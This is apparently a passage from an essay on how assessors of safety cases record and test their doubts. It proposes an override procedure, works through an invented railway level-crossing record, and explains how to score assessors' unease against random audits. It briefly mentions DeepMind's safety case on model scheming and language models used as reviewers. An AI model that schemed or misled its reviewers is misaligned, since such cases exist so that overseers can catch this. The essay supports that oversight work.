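The other case study is about a program encoded in DNA molecules, and Gohar and colleagues have published twelve more cards for other systems. They have not yet studied how assessors or developers use the cards. The card also lacks some fields that a record of an override would need. It describes a challenge to an argument, not a decision that departs from one, so it has no field for what the argument alone would have supported.

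### The assessor's own argument

A form is most useful to people who already have a doubt. Assessors who write their own argument about a system may find doubts they would otherwise have missed. Gao, Karpati and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System*, using documents that a reactor's designers had submitted to the NRC. With advice from an experienced assessor, they built an argument for the claim that no credible failure in the equipment that feeds signals to the protection system would keep it from shutting the reactor down in an emergency.

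Such a narrow claim suits an assessor, though no designer would choose it as the top of a safety case, because it spans separate parts of the designer's argument. Supporting it takes evidence both that the requirements are right and that the finished system meets them, so the assessor can check whether those two parts of the case connect. Gao and colleagues also gave "other failures" a separate branch, because the regulations they worked from were openly incomplete and following them could not guarantee that the designers had thought of everything.

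They suggest three supports for a claim that a team has identified all the hazards. The method must be likely to find them, the team must be qualified, and a proper search for more hazards must have found none. The level-crossing company's case covered the method and the team but not the further search. An assessor who had written down all three before opening the case could have seen the gap immediately, without first feeling uneasy.

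This approach has limits. Gao and colleagues expect different teams to produce different arguments from the same documents, so a mismatch between the assessor's argument and the company's isn't necessarily a fault. They published only part of one example and didn't measure whether assessors who write their own arguments find more problems.

Hauge, Katta and colleagues (2018), in *Safety Demonstration*, propose a way to keep the assessor's opinions separate from the company's claims. The assessor draws the argument as a diagram, with their own claims in a different colour, and attaches a decision to each part on a scale from "acceptable" to "rejectable". They rate their confidence in each decision on a separate scale, from "certain" to "lack of confidence". They must also justify leaving any part unexamined.

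The two scales work well for recording unease. The crossing assessor could mark the claim about the hazard log "acceptable" with "low confidence", which describes the assessor's state of mind better than a signature or a refusal would. Hauge and colleagues had not tried the notation with working assessors, but they called this the most important next step.

### What language models can check

Language models can take over some of the routine checking. *LLMs as Judges* reports an experiment in which four models produced 960 reviews of four published assurance cases. The models were good at finding some explicit faults. In the case for a pump that gives patients painkillers, one model correctly flagged that nothing supported the claim that the designers had dealt with overdoses. Another model wrongly flagged a second claim with the same label, which had plenty of support. All four missed some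 unfinished claims. Their quality scores for the cases mostly agreed no better than chance would predict.

The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so their error rates are a poor guide to what a model would miss today. The models also wrongly flagged parts of the argument that referred to outside documents, because the researchers could not supply those documents. A more capable model would still need the company's working papers to discover that a single team had filled in the crossing's hazard log from a template.

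Models can also generate many defeaters, and someone then has to separate the good ones from the bad. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) used 171 AI-written defeaters for a car's cruise control and for the Large Hadron Collider's machine protection system. Two safety experts had scored how well each defeater identified a flaw, its location and why it mattered. They often disagreed. When scoring the explanations of why the flaw mattered in the cruise-control defeaters, they gave the same score 56% of the time, and chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement.

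Rohlinger and colleagues trained a classifier on the defeaters that the experts had scored alike, and it achieved an average accuracy score of 0.84 out of 1. The classifier could save time on clear cases, but it can't settle unclear ones, because the experts didn't agree on an answer it could learn.

A sensible division of labour is for the assessor to form a first view and for a model to then look for missing support, duplicates and contradictions. One of the tests that Barrett and colleagues devised in 2026 guards against relying too heavily on this help by requiring the decision-maker to defend the case without automated assistance.

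### A procedure for overrides

The following procedure combines these tools with the evidence on expert judgment. Nobody has tried it as a whole. The first step applies to every case an assessor reviews, and the others apply when the assessor's view differs from what the argument alone would support.

1. Before reading the company's own confidence rating, the assessor writes down whether they would sign, whether they are uneasy, and about which part of the case.
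2. The assessor states the direction of the override: to stop or to proceed.
3. The assessor gives the reason, or writes "no reason yet".
4. The assessor names the evidence that would settle the matter either way.
5. The assessor sets a date on which the override lapses.
6. Someone independent of both the company and the assessor examines the response and answers in writing.

The order matters in the first step because a figure such as "98% confident" is hard to forget once the assessor has read it. The six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case followed a similar order, reading it alone and noting their concerns before starting the structured analysis. If assessors see early drafts, they should write the first entry when they read the first draft. Otherwise the record will leave out every doubt the company resolved before submitting the final version.

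In the third step, the assessor may answer "no reason yet", and that is enough to begin a search. Goodwin's forecasters made fewer needless changes when they had to give a reason, but an assessor who must give one before anyone will start looking may invent it. The fourth step gives the company something definite to do during the search.

Putting a date on an override prevents an unexplained doubt from becoming a permanent veto, which could happen under Barrett and colleagues' rule for unease. On that date, an assessor who has withheld approval must sign, state a defeater, or persuade a second assessor to renew the hold for another fixed period. If the override is a decision to proceed, the approval expires on that date unless the missing evidence has arrived.

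Safety cases also need expiry dates. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers ask how long a case remains valid and why. DeepMind's case depended on its model lacking certain abilities, but some of those abilities make AI products more useful, so the company had reason to develop them. The reviewers wanted the case to specify which model behaviours would show that the argument no longer held.

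The record also needs a definite ending. Assurance 2.0 already supplies one for stated defeaters. As Barrett and colleagues applied it in 2025, the case fails if developers can neither remove nor reduce a significant doubt. If nobody finds a reason for the unease, the record needs a different ending, such as "lapsed, unexplained", so that the unease isn't later counted as an answered doubt.

An override to proceed should meet further conditions, because somebody usually wants the approval and other people bear the risk. "No reason yet" should not be an acceptable entry. The assessor should compare the harm of waiting with the harm of being wrong. A second person who gains nothing from approval should also sign, much as the Basel rules require for credit ratings. The approval can include limits on use. If the crossing had to open before the test reports were ready, for example, the assessor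 might approve it for four weeks, with trains at reduced speed and staff guarding the road.

### The crossing assessor's record

The assessor of the invented crossing began with unease and no reason, then discovered the template. Suppose that the second search for hazards has now taken place and found something. The complete record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Level-crossing controller, first complete draft of the safety case |
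| First view, 2 March | Uneasy. The assessor wrote this before reading the company's confidence rating |
| What the argument alone supports | Signing, because every step passes review |
| Decision and confidence | All claims acceptable. High confidence in each, except low confidence that the company has identified all the hazards |
| Direction | To stop |
| Reason on 2 March | No reason yet. The hazard log seems too tidy |
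| Source of the doubt | Assessor 14, a signalling engineer with long experience of reviewing crossings |
| What would settle it | A second team searches for hazards without seeing the first log. If it finds nothing that needs a new safeguard, the assessor will sign |
| Harm of waiting | The keeper sometimes forgets to lower the barriers. The railway will post a second keeper |
| Override lapses | 30 April |
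| Reason on 9 March | One team produced the whole log from a template, which may have left out a kind of hazard. The doubt is now a defeater and the override ends |
| Company's response, 10 April | The second team found that traffic queuing for the nearby junction can trap cars on the track |
| Independent answer, 14 April | An engineer from another railway agrees that the hazard is real and that no safeguard in the case covers it |
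| Outcome, 20 June | The company has added a radar that keeps trains at a red signal while a vehicle is on the crossing. The assessor signs |
| Score | Material flaw. Two judges agreed on this without knowing that the assessor had been uneasy |

The override lasted only a week, but the assessor kept the 2 March entry in the record after finding a reason for the concern. If the assessor had replaced the entry, the file would show an ordinary defeater, and nobody could tell that it began as unexplained unease.

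If the second team had found nothing, the assessor would have signed by 30 April and the record would count as a false alarm. That would not discredit the assessor, because someone whose raised doubts all proved justified would probably be withholding many others.

Identifying an assessor by number, as in "Assessor 14", is a compromise between naming assessors and leaving them anonymous. Gohar and colleagues recommend recording people's expertise instead of their names to protect their privacy, but the Basel rules require banks to record who was responsible. Without some identifier, nobody can compare one assessor's record with another's. A number makes this possible, provided that somebody outside the assessor's management holds the list of names.

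### Scoring doubts when accidents are rare

An organisation can check whether its assessors' doubts led to the discovery of material flaws in safety cases, and it can do this much sooner than if it waited for accidents to show whether the doubts were sound. It first has to define a material flaw. A reasonable definition is a fault that, if known, would have required a new safeguard, a change to the system or substantial new evidence before approval, which excludes minor errors such as a wrong page number.

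Suppose an organisation's assessors review 1,000 cases that pass the ordinary checks and flag 40 that make them uneasy. Investigators examine all 40, and they examine 100 randomly chosen cases from the other 960 just as thoroughly.

| | Cases investigated | With a material flaw | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the assessor | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Not flagged, drawn at random | 100 | 3 | 3% |

In this invented example, the assessors' unease helps predict which cases are flawed. If flagged and unflagged cases were equally likely to be flawed, a difference this large in the assessors' favour would occur by chance only about once in 5,000 tries. The size of the difference is less certain because there are so few cases. The true rate of flaws could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40% for flagged cases and from 1% to 8.5% for the rest.

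The random audit is essential because a determined reader can find something wrong with many long documents. Without it, the organisation would know only that a quarter of the flagged cases had a material flaw. That could mean that the assessors were perceptive, or that weeks of searching would turn up a material flaw in a quarter of all cases. The audit found flaws in 3 cases out of 100. If it had found them in 25, the assessors' unease would have been no better than random selection at identifying flawed cases.

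The audit also helps estimate how many flawed cases the assessors miss. If 3% of the 960 unflagged cases are flawed, the assessors missed about 29 and flagged only 10 of the roughly 39 flawed cases, or about a quarter. Their unease is a good reason to look harder at a case, but its absence is weak evidence that the case is sound.

The unflagged cases have to be chosen at random. If managers picked them, they might choose the ones that looked doubtful, which would make the assessors' unease seem less informative than it is, or the tidiest ones, which would make it seem more informative. The investigators should not know which cases the assessors flagged, because they would probably search those harder.

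Someone still has to judge which flaws are material, and such judgments can differ badly, as they did between the two experts who scored the AI-written defeaters. Two judges should therefore decide separately, with a third to settle disagreements, and the organisation should report how often the first two agreed. If the judges don't know which cases were flagged, their honest mistakes will usually narrow the gap between flagged and unflagged cases, so such mistakes are unlikely to explain a large gap.

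These scores measure whether assessors can recognise a weak safety case. They don't measure how often the systems were dangerous, because a system can be safe even if its safety case has a material flaw. The organisation will have too few cases to score most individuals, so it makes sense to score the whole group first and compare individuals only after several years.

Overrides to proceed need to be evaluated differently, since everybody already knows that the case has a gap. They should be rare enough for investigators to follow up each one when it expires. Suppose assessors approve 20 systems before the test reports are ready, and the reports then reveal a serious fault in 6. If the same tests reveal such a fault in only 1 of every 20 ordinary cases, the assessors' confidence was misplaced, even if none of the 20 systems has had an accident.

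### Would people use it honestly?

Some assessors will invent reasons anyway, because "no reason yet" looks weak beside a colleague's neat explanation. Senior assessors can make that answer respectable by giving it themselves. Over time, reviewers will also be able to detect some invented reasons from the records. If the company keeps fixing the problems an assessor names and the assessor still refuses to sign, those problems were probably not the real source of the doubt.

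Fear may be harder to deal with. In the example above, 30 of the 40 flags led to nothing, and a manager could easily call that a 75% error rate. Assessors who expect this will stop flagging cases. People who filed formal dissents at the NRC reported harm to their careers, and a hostile manager could also use a score against an assessor. The organisation should keep individual scores out of decisions about pay and promotion, and tell everyone in advance that most flags will be false alarms. If assessors still keep quiet about doubts they would once have recorded, the random audit should show a rising rate of flaws among unflagged cases.

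An assessor might also flag cases for self-protection, so that they can say they were uneasy if something later goes wrong. This would not earn a good score, because an assessor who flagged all 1,000 cases would find material flaws in about 4% of them, which is the average for all cases and no evidence of skill.

Companies can similarly leave out awkward defeaters, or fill their records with trivial ones to look thorough. Gohar and colleagues call this "defeater hacking" and suggest formal standards for completeness, automatic searches of failure histories and third-party assessment. An assessor's own argument is another protection, because it doesn't start from the company's list of defeaters.

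Confidentiality is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. A company could publish the number of overrides in each direction, how many it resolved and how many involved a material flaw, without describing the technical problems. An outside auditor could then read the full records. Barrett and colleagues similarly want a trail of documents about the decision-maker's understanding that a third party can inspect. In a small company, however, even totals can reveal too much. If it released one model this year and reports one override to proceed, everyone will know which release the override concerned.

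The strongest objection is the amount of work involved. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, so a hundred random audits of that depth would take more than 33 person-years. Gohar and colleagues accept that complete documentation takes time and that organisations will have to settle for less. But an audit can be much narrower than a full review. If two people could repeat a crossing's hazard search in a week, a hundred such audits would take about four person-years, which a national railway could spread over several years.

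AI developers also produce too few safety cases to fill the table above, but they could score individual claims instead. Anthropic's August report on misalignment has eight, and METR already gives separate verdicts on a company's claims and on the reasoning behind them. But claims in the same report share authors and evidence, so eight claims provide less information than eight separate cases. At three such reports a year, a company would need more than four years to collect a hundred claims, and by then its assessors would be judging very different models.
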